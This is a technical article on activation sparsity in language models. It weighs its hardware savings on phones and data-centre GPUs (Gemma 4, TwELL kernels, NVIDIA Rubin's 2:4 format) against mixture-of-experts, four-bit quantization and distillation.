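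Gemma 4 E4B has more layers than its predecessor, and its feed-forward layers are narrower. It needs 6% fewer feed-forward multiplications than its predecessor does on software that can't skip zeros, and 14% more than its predecessor does on software that skips all of them. So for most people who download the model, Google could remove the sparsity without increasing the computation in the feed-forward layers.

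### Why might Google have dropped it?

Google has not published a reason for the change. Unfamiliarity with the technique is an unlikely one, because four of Gemma 4's core contributors (Alek Andreev, Utku Evci, Jiaxian Guo and Shreya Pathak) also co-wrote the Spark Transformer paper. Gemma 4 E4B has different dimensions from Gemma 3n, so Google couldn't simply reuse the old weights and had to choose the feed-forward design again, which made it a convenient time for the change.

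Quality may have played a part, since the gap widened in the experiment without a predictor. But Google had already accepted whatever loss ten sparse layers caused in Gemma 3n, and it has published no comparison of the same model with and without sparse layers. Gemma 4's large improvements on benchmarks don't show whether quality was a reason, because so much else changed.

Slow training is a poor explanation, because statistical top-k added very little time on Google's chips. The demands of running the model are a more plausible one. Google DeepMind chose Gemma 4's quantized formats to suit the most popular open-source programs and to run efficiently on available hardware. Activation sparsity fits those aims badly, because it doesn't speed up a program that lacks special code for it. It also saves far less than quantization, which shrinks E4B from 9.0 GB to 2.3 GB. Ten sparse layers would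 cut the data a phone reads for each token by only about a tenth.

Another addition to Gemma 4 weakens the on-device case for sparsity. Every model comes with a drafter for speculative decoding, and a phone that checks five drafted tokens at once has to read the weights of any neuron that is active for at least one of them. If each token independently activates 5% of the neurons, the five together activate 23%, and the share of a sparse layer's weights that the phone can skip falls from 63% to 52%. Nearby tokens might share more neurons, but You et al. saw almost no gain from sharing when they processed two tokens together. The drafter therefore reduces the benefit of sparsity without removing it, and it speeds up the whole model.

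The other components missing from Gemma 4 may be the best clue to why Google dropped activation sparsity. Gemma 3n had two other unusual components. AltUp carries several versions of each token's vector through the network, and LAuReL adds a small trained path to the connection around each layer. The configuration of Gemma 4 E4B has entries for neither. The model keeps per-layer embeddings, which give each layer its own table containing a small vector for each token. Google DeepMind says these make better use of parameters on devices, because the tables are large but the model only needs quick lookups. It also still lets some layers reuse the stored attention data of others, which saves memory on long inputs. Both of these features save memory without requiring anyone to write sparse kernels.

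This pattern suggests that Google was simplifying the design and removed sparsity along with other parts that weren't useful enough to keep. Sparsity saved at most a fifth of the feed-forward arithmetic, and only with special software, so Google would have lost little by dropping it. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the published facts better than the explanation that Google discovered sparsity harms quality.

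This episode weakens the hope that developers will adopt sparse models for efficiency. Google had its own method, some of the researchers who developed it were on the Gemma 4 team, and the models were meant for the devices where sparsity helps most, yet the feature seems to have lasted one generation. Whether Google uses it in its closed Gemini models is unknown. The evidence counts most heavily against partial sparsity of the kind in Gemma 3n. As far as the published settings show, Google has not released a Gemma model with the complete Spark Transformer design, so the version with the larger savings has not been tried in the same way. That design's best results also came from processors with little computing power to spare, while the leading models run on chips with much more.

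## How much does it save on data-centre chips?

A data-centre chip processes many tokens at once, so each zero activation saves less than it would if the chip processed one token at a time. When a server writes replies for 64 users, the chip reads each weight from memory once and uses it for all 64 current tokens. It can skip a neuron's weights only if none of the 64 tokens activates that neuron. The same is true when the server reads one user's prompt, because it processes thousands of prompt tokens together.

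### The batching problem

Suppose each token activates a share p of a layer's neurons, independently of the other tokens. A neuron stays silent for all B tokens in a batch with probability (1 − p)^B, so the batch as a whole needs this share of the neurons:

`1 − (1 − p)^B`

The table gives the result at three levels of sparsity. The first is the average for Nemotron-H-8B, NVIDIA's squared-ReLU model, and the second is the target in Gemma 3n's sparse layers. The third is close to the average in a model that Cetin and colleagues trained with their recommended settings.

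| Tokens in the batch | 7.3% active per token | 5% active per token | 30 of 5,632 active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 45% | 34% | 4% |
| 64 | 99% | 96% | 29% |
| 512 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

At 95% sparsity, then, a batch of 64 tokens needs about 96% of the neurons, and the chip has almost nothing to skip.

Real batches need fewer neurons than this because tokens tend to activate the same ones. Suppose a tenth of the neurons are active for 41% of tokens and the rest for 1%. Each token still activates 5% of the neurons on average, but a batch of 64 tokens now needs about 53% of them instead of 96%. *SVDP* (2026), a paper on predicting which neurons a token will need, describes neuron activity in language models as following a power law, which is similarly uneven. It also notes that the savings still shrink with batching, and that skipping whole experts then works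 better than skipping neurons.

*Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in OPT-66B, an older ReLU model with 66 billion parameters. The early layers stayed sparse even in large batches, because each token activates under 1% of their neurons. Deeper layers lost their sparsity as the batch grew. If Gemma's layers behave similarly, this may be partly why Google put Gemma 3n's sparsity in its first ten layers.

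Batching also reduces the feed-forward layers' share of the running time. All users share the feed-forward weights, but each user has a separate store of attention data, so the time spent on attention grows almost in proportion to the batch. Shrestha and colleagues therefore skipped whole attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. This saving doesn't depend on the batch size, because each user's attention runs separately. Their system generated tokens up to 2.2 times as fast as the dense OPT models and up to twice as fast as a conventional activation-sparsity system. The conventional system was therefore only slightly faster than the dense model in large batches. For Llama models, which use SwiGLU, the team left the feed-forward layers dense.

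### Sakana AI and NVIDIA's kernels

Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, focused on reducing arithmetic rather than memory reads. In principle, batching doesn't reduce this saving. A batch of 512 tokens may need 93% of the neurons in total, but each token still needs multiplications only for the 30 neurons it uses. In practice, the saving is hard to achieve because most of a GPU's computing power is in its tensor cores, which multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero values don't fill those blocks.

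Their models combine a ReLU gate with an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss that pushes activations towards zero. The penalty is a small coefficient times the average absolute value of h over all neurons, tokens and layers. Without it, their 1.5-billion-parameter model activates an average of 911 of its 5,632 neurons per token, which makes it about 84% sparse. (The team's text puts sparsity at just over 20%, which doesn't match the count.) With the penalty they recommend, 29 neurons are active, which makes it 99.5% sparse.

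These zeros save time only if the chip can record which neurons are active in less time than it saves by skipping the rest. A GPU multiplies large matrices by dividing the result into tiles and giving each tile to a separate group of threads. The usual sparse format, ELLPACK, packs all of a token's non-zero values at the start of its row. No group can do this alone, because where its values go depends on how many non-zeros the other groups have found. The chip therefore has to write out the full row, including the zeros, and then run another kernel to pack it.

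Cetin and colleagues' format, TwELL (tile-wise ELLPACK), packs each tile separately. Suppose a token's gate values are 0, 3, 0, 0 in one tile and 0, 0, 1, 0 in the next. The first group of threads records the value 3 at neuron 2, and the second records the value 1 at neuron 7. Each group does this before its results leave the chip's fast local memory, so the chip never has to write the full row to main memory.

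A second kernel computes the rest of the layer. It works through each token's list of active neurons and adds each neuron's contribution to the output straight away, so the chip never stores the full vector h. Tokens in the same text tend to activate the same neurons, so the weights loaded for one token are often still in the chip's cache when the kernel uses them for another.

Training needs a different format because the number of active neurons varies widely between tokens. The most active token in a layer often activates more than ten times as many neurons as the average token. The training kernels therefore store up to 128 values per token in a compact table and move any token that exceeds this limit to a dense backup, which the tensor cores process normally.

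The team timed dense and sparse models on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, using sequences of 2,048 tokens. The percentages for each sparse model are relative to a dense ReLU model of the same size. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks.

| Parameters | Forward-pass speed | Energy per token | Training speed | Peak training memory | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% | −19.2% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
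| 1 billion | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% | −25.5% | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% | −28.1% | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% | +22.3% | 49.1% | 48.8% |

Part of the largest model's training speedup came from processing more tokens at once on each GPU, rather than from skipped arithmetic. Sparse activations take up less memory, and at 2 billion parameters the team used the freed space for the extra tokens, which raised peak memory above the dense model's. At 0.5 billion parameters, sparse training was slightly slower than dense training.

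The forward-pass timings are for whole sequences, as when a server reads a prompt. They don't cover writing replies token by token, where memory reads matter more and the batching calculation applies. The speedup grows with model size, but the larger models differ from the smaller ones only in having more layers, 38 instead of 8, so the trend is little guide to the speedup in a leading model with much wider layers.

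### Why 1.2 times and not 2.1?

On paper, a sparse model could run much faster than this. If feed-forward layers account for 80% of the arithmetic, and the gate matrix (a third of that) still runs in full, the share of the work that remains is

`0.20 + 0.80 × 1/3 = 0.47`

even if the active neurons cost nothing. The speedup could then be at most 1/0.47, or about 2.1 times.

The 80% figure applies to larger models than these. Based on the published dimensions, feed-forward layers account for about 60% of the arithmetic in the 2-billion-parameter model, which lowers the ceiling to about 1.7 times.

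A bigger reason for the gap is that the up and down projections account for a smaller share of the running time than of the arithmetic. In one experiment, the team raised the penalty on the 1.5-billion-parameter model until less than one neuron per layer was active on average. The two projections then took almost no time, yet the model ran only about 30% faster. They make up nearly 40% of its arithmetic, so removing them should have made it about 1.6 times as fast. They apparently take up less than a quarter of the running time, because GPUs are most efficient at large dense multiplications. Attention and moving data take more time than their arithmetic would suggest, and sparse neurons don't speed up either. Packing the gate values also adds some work.

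Each active neuron is also slow to process, because the second kernel uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units instead of its tensor cores and has to fetch weights from scattered places in memory. The speedup therefore disappears quickly as more neurons become active. Although one version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 98% sparse, with 108 active neurons per token, it ran only 1.9% faster than the dense model. With 911 active neurons, the sparse kernels slowed the model down.

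On an H100, these kernels would probably slow down sparse models like the ones developers have released. In a layer with 5,632 neurons, 95% sparsity leaves about 280 active, and Nemotron-H's 92.7% leaves about 410. ReLU and squared ReLU produce too few zeros without a sparsity penalty, so a developer who wants the 20% speedup has to train for sparsity of about 99%.

Sparsity may save less on more powerful chips. Cetin and colleagues also timed training on the RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with weaker tensor cores, and got larger speedups from sparsity than on the H100. Dense multiplications took about twice as long as on the H100, and some of the sparse operations ran faster. They conclude that sparsity could help people with cheaper hardware, which fits Google's results on CPUs. Developers of leading models instead buy the chips with the fastest dense multiplication. According to NVIDIA, the tensor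 cores in its new Rubin GPUs do twice as much work per clock cycle as those in Blackwell, the previous generation.

### Does quality survive?

Cetin and colleagues describe the loss of quality at their recommended setting as negligible. Their benchmark averages support this, but all seven benchmarks consist of short multiple-choice questions on common sense or school science. One of them, CommonsenseQA, can't show a loss at 2 billion parameters, because both models of that size score about 21% and guessing among the five options would give 20%.

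Prediction error, a more sensitive measure, is higher for the sparse model. At 1.5 billion parameters, it is 2.297 for the sparse model, 2.255 for the dense ReLU model and 2.240 for a SiLU version. This makes the sparse model's perplexity about 4% higher than the ReLU model's and 6% higher than the SiLU model's. The SiLU model is the fairer comparison for most developers, because they would have to give up SiLU to adopt sparsity. It also scores higher on the benchmarks, averaging 47.1% against 46.2%.

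There isn't much room to push sparsity further. In one of the team's comparisons, accuracy is 44.8% with a penalty 1.5 times as strong as the recommended one, against 46.4% with no penalty, although they say elsewhere that the stronger penalty causes essentially no drop in task performance.

The recommended setting also leaves over 30% of neurons dead, meaning inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens. The model stores and multiplies by these neurons' gate weights for no benefit. This problem is probably fixable. In a first test, the team mixed random noise into the gate weights of dead neurons after every training step, which revived nearly all of them. Accuracy rose to 46.6%, and the speedup was 19.1%.

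Seven short benchmarks can't show whether a leading model would still be able to write long programs, follow an argument over thousands of tokens or recall obscure facts. A model with 2 billion parameters can do little of this even without sparsity, so it has little ability to lose. The training runs were also short, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model that trains for much longer has more to store and may need the capacity that the sparsity penalty removes. Nobody has published a test of 99% sparsity at anything like the scale of a leading model.

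Results from other kinds of sparsity show that a loss in accuracy can be easy to miss on the wrong benchmark. Shrestha and colleagues collected published scores for Llama 2 7B after various conversions to sparse activations. Zeroing half of the activations with a method called TEAL lowered the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, only from 78.1% to 77.8%, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, from 45.8% to 40.5%. Converting the model to ReLU lowered PIQA to 77.9% and MMLU to 38.6%. Both methods change a model that has already been trained, so they may do more damage than training with sparsity from the start.

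Perplexity can mislead too. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and retrained it on 1 billion tokens. The resulting model had a perplexity of 8.19, close to the 8.13 of a version that other researchers had retrained on 13 billion tokens. But it solved only 30% of a sample of school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 61% for the other version. Qin tested weight sparsity, but the same gap between perplexity and reasoning could easily go unnoticed in models with sparse activations.

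### Sparsity inside NVIDIA's Rubin chip

NVIDIA has built a different kind of activation sparsity, called 2:4 sparsity, into its Rubin chips, which were due to reach customers from autumn 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. From every four adjacent activation values, the chip keeps two, records their positions and treats the other two as zeros. The tensor cores can then multiply up to twice as fast, because the regular pattern lets them skip the zeros without searching for them.

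The 2:4 format avoids much of the trouble that irregular zeros cause. Every token has the same number of non-zero values, so large batches run efficiently. But those values are in different positions for different tokens, so the chip still has to read all the weights. The format therefore helps more with reading long prompts, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, than with writing replies, where memory usually is.

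NVIDIA's GPUs have supported 2:4 sparsity for weights since the Ampere generation of 2020, with little success. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that "nobody used it". To use it, developers would have had to remove half of a model's weights and then retrain the model. Qin reports that the widely used serving program vLLM dropped support for the format in 2026 because so few people relied on it.

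Choosing which activations to set to zero for each token avoids the retraining. Alanova, Kazistova and colleagues had argued for hardware of this kind in *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025). They point out that activation sparsity adapts to the input and leaves the weights intact, whereas removing weights can do permanent damage. Fine-tuning can repair some of the damage, but they warn that it is often too expensive and can weaken a model's safety training.

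NVIDIA's description focuses on attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a score for every earlier token, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer uses these weights to average the earlier tokens' value vectors. Rubin computes all the scores but keeps only two of every four before the softmax. The softmax then processes half as many values, and the multiplication by the value vectors can use the fast sparse mode. The output has the same dense form, so the rest of the model doesn't need to change.

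The effect on the output depends on the scores. If four neighbouring tokens have scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a softmax over just those four gives them weights of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. Dropping the last two changes the first two only slightly, to 0.73 and 0.27. If all four scores are equal, the chip discards half of the information. Dropping two tokens is risky when three or four important ones, such as the pieces of an unusual name, fall in the same group.

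None of this makes any neurons sparse. The main evidence that Rubin's sparsity extends to feed-forward layers is ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report of an NVIDIA talk at a chip conference. In the talk, NVIDIA said that the chip can skip near-zero values throughout the transformer block, including the feed-forward layers. The model's operator turns this on with a flag in the serving software, and NVIDIA claims that most models need no changes or fine-tuning. Ibarra and colleagues also say that the feature works on feed-forward activations.

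The possible saving depends on which matrix inputs are sparse. If 2:4 sparsity applies to the inputs of all three matrices in a gated block, and feed-forward layers account for 80% of the arithmetic, the maximum overall speedup is about 1.7 times. Of these inputs, only h consists of neuron activations. Applying sparsity to h alone speeds up just the down projection, which limits the overall speedup to about 1.15 times.

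Sparsity also raises Rubin's advertised speed. NVIDIA advertises up to 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion operations per second, for inference with its 4-bit NVFP4 numbers. Tom's Hardware labels this figure "with sparsity" and lists 35 petaflops for training in the same format. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) compares the 50 with Blackwell's 10 and reports a fivefold gain without mentioning sparsity. Without sparsity, the peak for inference is probably also 35 petaflops. If so, sparsity adds about 43% to the peak, and Rubin without it reaches 3.5 times Blackwell's figure rather than five.

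### What independent tests suggest

NVIDIA's evidence for its accuracy claims comes from its own slides. When Ibarra and colleagues wrote in July 2026, the company had published no accuracy data. At the conference, it showed dense and sparse versions of an AI-generated portrait that looked almost identical. ServeTheHome called this comparison "just one handpicked data point". NVIDIA also showed benchmark results in which a large Qwen3.5 model scored about the same with and without sparsity. There appear to be no independent tests on Rubin itself.

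Early Rubin customers may not need activation sparsity. The cloud company CoreWeave published speed results for a pre-production Rubin system running DeepSeek R1, and Ibarra and colleagues saw no sign that it had used activation sparsity. By their comparison, the system still produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the latest Blackwell system at ordinary response speeds, and about four times as many at 200 tokens per second per user. Ibarra and colleagues hadn't verified CoreWeave's numbers.

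Qin's tests are the closest independent evidence. They cover 2:4 sparsity on three older NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They also partly separate the two components of NVIDIA's claim.

The results for attention are fairly encouraging. Qin used the same rule, keeping the two largest of every four scores before the softmax, and compared it with dense attention in formats with the same theoretical speed. Accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 1 percentage point higher to 4 points lower. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find details in long texts, sparse attention did better, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly, perhaps because dropping weak scores sharpens attention. However, selecting and packing the scores took so long on these older GPUs that attention ran at about half its dense speed. Rubin has hardware for that step, so it may avoid the slowdown.

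Sparse inputs to the linear layers did much worse. Linear layers are the model's ordinary matrix multiplications, including those in the feed-forward block. When Qin applied 2:4 sparsity to all their inputs in Qwen3-8B, using 8-bit numbers, accuracy on GSM8K was 26 points lower than with dense 4-bit inputs. NVIDIA says most models can tolerate close to this much sparsity without fine-tuning. Qin's result doesn't refute that claim, because larger models usually tolerate more sparsity and NVIDIA's software may leave sensitive layers dense, but it is a good reason not to accept the claim until someone outside NVIDIA has tested it on a reasoning task.

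The loss is large because 2:4 sparsity discards two values from every group of four, whether or not they matter. If the values follow a normal distribution, the two smallest carry about 13% of the group's total squared size, so dropping them causes a relative error of 36%. Storing the remaining values more precisely doesn't reduce this error.

The savings were also modest. Qin found that 16-bit activations with 2:4 sparsity ran at 80% to 89% of the speed of dense 8-bit activations, including the time taken to choose the zeros. Sparsity helped only when combined with the lowest precision that a chip supports. Even then, the best demonstration used sparse weights rather than sparse activations. On an H100, a retrained 8-bit model processed prompts 27% faster than its dense equivalent.

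A model with trained sparsity would fit Rubin's format far better, because most of the values the chip discards would already be zero. If 5% of neurons are active, independently of one another, about one in 2,000 groups of four would contain more than two active neurons. At Nemotron-H's 7.3%, the proportion is about one in 700. A squared-ReLU model could therefore use 2:4 sparsity in its down projection with almost no loss. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (Haziza, Chou and colleagues, 2025) explored this combination before Rubin came out, with SwiGLU and squared-ReLU models of equal size trained on up to 209 billion tokens.

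The speedup for such a model would be limited. In an ungated block, the down projection is half of the arithmetic, so if feed-forward layers account for 80% of the model's total, doubling the projection's speed would make the whole model at most 1.25 times as fast. Extra zeros also don't make the chip any faster. At 80% sparsity, only about 3% of groups would have more than two active neurons, so a developer would gain little from going to 95% or 99%. Feynman, the generation after Rubin, might change this. Ibarra and colleagues expect it to have instructions that avoid loading and storing zeros, although nobody outside NVIDIA can yet measure how much these would save.

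## Do mixture-of-experts, quantization and distillation leave room for it?

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) and quantization each save several times as much on servers as the roughly 20% that Cetin and colleagues gained from very sparse neurons. They leave some room for activation sparsity, but they reduce the amount it could save. MoE might also turn into activation sparsity if its experts keep getting smaller.

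### Mixture-of-experts

In the usual MoE router, which *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) sets out, each expert (feed-forward block) has a vector of the same length as the token's vector x. The router multiplies the two to get a score for every expert, keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1. The layer then computes

`y = sum over the chosen experts of weight × expert(x)`

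If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the chip doesn't run the others.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each of its 61 layers runs six of 384 experts for each token, plus a shared expert that every token uses. Each expert has 3,072 neurons and about 66 million parameters. Together the experts hold about 1.55 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 28 billion. Only 1.8% of the feed-forward neurons run for a given token, so the model is already about 98% sparse by that measure, in blocks of 3,072 neurons.

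The model computes every neuron in a chosen expert. The server sorts the tokens in a batch by expert and multiplies each group by that expert's full matrices. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, each of the 384 experts gets 64 tokens on average, which tensor cores can process as an ordinary dense multiplication.

MoE only partly avoids the batching problem. If tokens are routed evenly and independently, a batch of 512 uses practically all 384 experts, so the server has to read nearly all the weights, just as it would with sparse neurons. But MoE still reduces the arithmetic and does what remains at full tensor-core speed, which isn't possible when the active neurons are scattered. Large servers also spread the experts over many GPUs, so each GPU reads only its own. The GPUs then have to send tokens to one another, but DeepSeek found that this takes less time than the experts' arithmetic and can overlap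 with it.

A fair comparison of quality sets an MoE model against dense models of various sizes. The table uses Google DeepMind's figures for three Gemma 4 models. One is an MoE model that activates eight of 128 experts in each layer, plus a shared expert.

| | 31B (dense) | 26B A4B (MoE) | 12B (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored, billions | 30.7 | 25.2 | 12.0 |
| Parameters used per token, billions | 30.7 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
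| Academic knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 85.2% | 82.6% | 77.2% |
| Very hard exam questions (HLE, no tools) | 19.5% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Agent tasks (Tau2) | 76.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Finding details in long texts (MRCR) | 66.4% | 44.1% | 43.4% |

The MoE model does worse than the 31B model on every listed benchmark, sometimes by a lot, but it uses an eighth as many parameters per token. It matches or beats the 12B model on nearly all of the benchmarks while using a third as many parameters per token. So in this comparison, MoE cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about three at similar quality, although the models may also differ in other ways.

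The MoE model needs more memory, however, because it stores twice as many parameters as the 12B model. This trade-off suits a data centre, where thousands of users share one copy of the weights. A single user's device must still have room for all 128 experts, although MoE does reduce its memory traffic. At four bits per weight, reading only the eight chosen experts lowers the traffic per layer from about 379 MB to 24 MB, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026).

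MoE models may also need more fresh data than dense ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that they overfit more when their training data repeats, in experiments with models of up to 8.5 billion parameters. Developers of leading open-weight models have adopted MoE anyway.

### Four-bit numbers

A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so a four-bit format needs a way to represent weights of very different sizes. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format allows 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. It divides the weights into blocks of 16 and multiplies each block by its own 8-bit scale. Another scale applies to the whole matrix.

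Suppose the largest weight in a block is 3. The format sets the scale to 0.5, so that 6 × 0.5 gives 3 exactly. A weight of 0.7 becomes 1.4 on this scale, rounds to 1.5 and is read back as 0.75. A weight of 0.1 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* explains that the rival format MXFP4 has larger rounding errors because it uses blocks of 32 and its scales must be powers of two.

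NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per value, including its scales. This reduces a model's memory by a factor of about 3.5 compared with 16-bit numbers and 1.8 compared with 8-bit ones, according to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*. The reduction in memory traffic doesn't depend on the number of users, because every weight is smaller whether or not a particular token needs it. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also multiply four-bit numbers at four times the 16-bit rate, and Blackwell Ultra chips at six times. These are peak rates for matrix multiplication, so the 2.43-fold gain that NVIDIA measured on Nemotron 3.5 Super is a better guide for a whole model.

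Using four bits seems to reduce quality only slightly, although most of the evidence comes from NVIDIA. When its engineers converted a finished DeepSeek-R1 model from eight bits to four, accuracy fell by 1% or less on key language tasks. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), they trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in four bits on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an eight-bit version. The four-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU Pro, against 62.62% for the eight-bit one. It did worse on coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, which the team suspects is noise. Training diverged when every linear layer used four bits, so the team kept about 16% of them at higher precision.

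The prediction error of NVIDIA's 4-bit model ended slightly more than 1.5% above the 8-bit model's. In Cetin and colleagues' experiments, sparsity raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's error by 1.9% over its dense ReLU version. The comparison is rough because the two pairs of models differed in size and training data. But for a similar increase in error, the 4-bit format gave two to three times the peak arithmetic speed and used about half the memory, while sparsity made the forward pass 19% faster.

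DeepSeek stores V4's routed experts in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. It trained the model with 4-bit weights during the last phase of training so that the model could adapt to the rounding. By my calculation, V4-Pro uses 15 GB of expert weights per token, compared with 56 GB at 16 bits. The arithmetic is no faster than with 8-bit weights yet, because current chips multiply a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation at the 8-bit rate.

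Quantization also depends on hardware support. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the smaller version of V4 on an older AMD design that has no four-bit matrix units. The software has to unpack the weights as it runs, which is one of the main sources of overhead. Unlike activation sparsity, quantization already has hardware support in current chips.

### Smaller models

Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to the next token. If the teacher gives "sofa" 60% and "couch" 35%, the student learns both figures, which contain more information than the one word in the training text. A student with half as many parameters needs roughly half the memory and arithmetic per token at any batch size. The teacher's software can run it without new kernels, because it has the same kinds of layers with smaller matrices.

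DeepSeek uses distillation to merge the skills of several models into one. For V4, it trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all. That model writes its own text, and at every token it learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. This replaced a stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek doesn't claim that the method reduces running costs.

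DeepSeek's two V4 models show what a developer gives up by serving a smaller model. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, about a quarter as many as V4-Pro. Before post-training, it scored nearly as well as V4-Pro on MMLU (88.7% against 90.1%) but much worse on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall (30.1% against 55.2%). DeepSeek trained both models from scratch, so the gap reflects their difference in size. Distillation probably wouldn't close it if a smaller model lacks room for the facts. V4-Flash can come close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks by thinking for longer, but this uses up some of the computation that its smaller size saves.

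Distillation therefore can't make a flagship model cheaper without making it worse. It competes with activation sparsity indirectly, by moving routine requests from the flagship to smaller models.

### The four methods compared

| | What it skips or shrinks | Typical saving | Hardware support | Retraining | Known use in leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE | Whole feed-forward blocks | About 3 times less arithmetic at similar quality (Gemma 4) | Good, because the work stays dense | Usually trained from the start | DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 (developers' reports) |
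| Quantization to four bits | Bits per number | 3.5 times less memory than 16 bits; 2.4 times the throughput (Nemotron 3.5 Super) | Built into NVIDIA's chips since Blackwell | None, or a short phase | DeepSeek-V4's experts, Nemotron 3 Ultra (developers' reports) |
| Distillation | The whole model | In proportion to the student's size | Any chip that runs the teacher | Full training of the student | DeepSeek-V4, to merge skills (developer's report) |
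| Activation sparsity | Single neurons | About 1.2 times the speed at over 99% sparsity (H100) | Custom kernels; 2:4 format on Rubin | From the start, or a long conversion | Zeros in Nemotron (developer's report and inference), with no evidence that anyone skips them |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published enough about their closed GPT, Claude and Gemini flagships to fill in the last column. These models probably use MoE, low-precision numbers or both, given how much computation each saves, but that is an inference.

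### What is left after the other savings?

The methods act on different things, so a developer can combine them. DeepSeek-V4 already combines MoE and quantization, and NVIDIA (2026) offers a four-bit version of Gemma 4 26B A4B. A developer can also add activation sparsity. Liu et al., in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, report that TEAL, their method for already trained models, lets a model generate text up to 1.8 times as fast at 50% sparsity and works with quantized weights.

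Sparsity saves less money, though, if it is added after MoE and quantization. Suppose a dense 16-bit model costs $100 to run, of which $80 goes to feed-forward layers. A 20% speedup from sparsity would save $16.70, or 21% of the feed-forward cost. Now suppose that MoE first cuts the feed-forward cost to a quarter, and that four-bit numbers then halve the whole bill. If sparsity still removes 21% of the feed-forward cost, it would save about $4.20 after MoE and $2.10 after both.

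| | Feed-forward cost | Other costs | Total | Saving from sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16 bits | $80 | $20 | $100 | $16.70 |
| With MoE | $20 | $20 | $40 | $4.20 |
| With MoE and four bits | $10 | $10 | $20 | $2.10 |

The saving in dollars is an eighth of what it was, and its share of the bill has fallen from 17% to 10%. Sparsity would be the last choice for a team that could work on only one of the three methods.

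Even this may be too optimistic, because quantization speeds up dense computation. Blackwell's four-bit gains come from its tensor cores, which the sparse kernels of Cetin and colleagues don't use for the active neurons. Unless someone writes sparse kernels that gain as much from four-bit arithmetic, skipping neurons could save nothing on a four-bit model, at least where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

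On the other hand, a 10% saving would be worth about $500 million a year to a developer that spent $5 billion a year on running its models, while a hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost $100 million. So the cost of engineering is not a convincing reason to ignore activation sparsity. The stronger reasons are that the same engineers could work on something with a larger return and that sparsity might make the flagship model slightly worse. DeepSeek's combined MoE kernel, for example, brought a larger speedup without changing the model's design.

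MoE models can also save more compute in simpler ways. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proposes running already trained models with half as many experts per token. In the paper's preliminary test on Gemma 4 26B A4B, giving the router's eight chosen experts equal weights raised perplexity by 34%, while choosing eight at random raised it by 2,436%, which shows that the router has to choose well. If halving the number of active experts preserves quality on hard tasks, it will be much easier to adopt than neuron-level sparsity, because existing MoE kernels can run the resulting model.

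### Are experts turning into neurons?

A more hopeful argument is that MoE is heading towards activation sparsity. In fine-grained MoE, developers replace a few large experts with many small ones. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) defines the change with a granularity factor G. The layer gets G times as many experts, each 1/G as wide, and the router picks G times as many for each token, so the number of active neurons stays the same.

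Smaller experts give the router more choices. It has eight options when it picks one of eight experts, but 35,960 when G = 4 and it picks four of 32 smaller ones, with the same amount of computation in the experts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) summarises a 2024 scaling law by Krajewski and colleagues as predicting better performance with finer experts.

If experts kept shrinking, each would eventually consist of one neuron. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) shows that an ordinary expert already has this form. In the notation used for gated blocks earlier, it computes

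`y = sum over neurons of f(x · gate column) × (x · up column) × down row`

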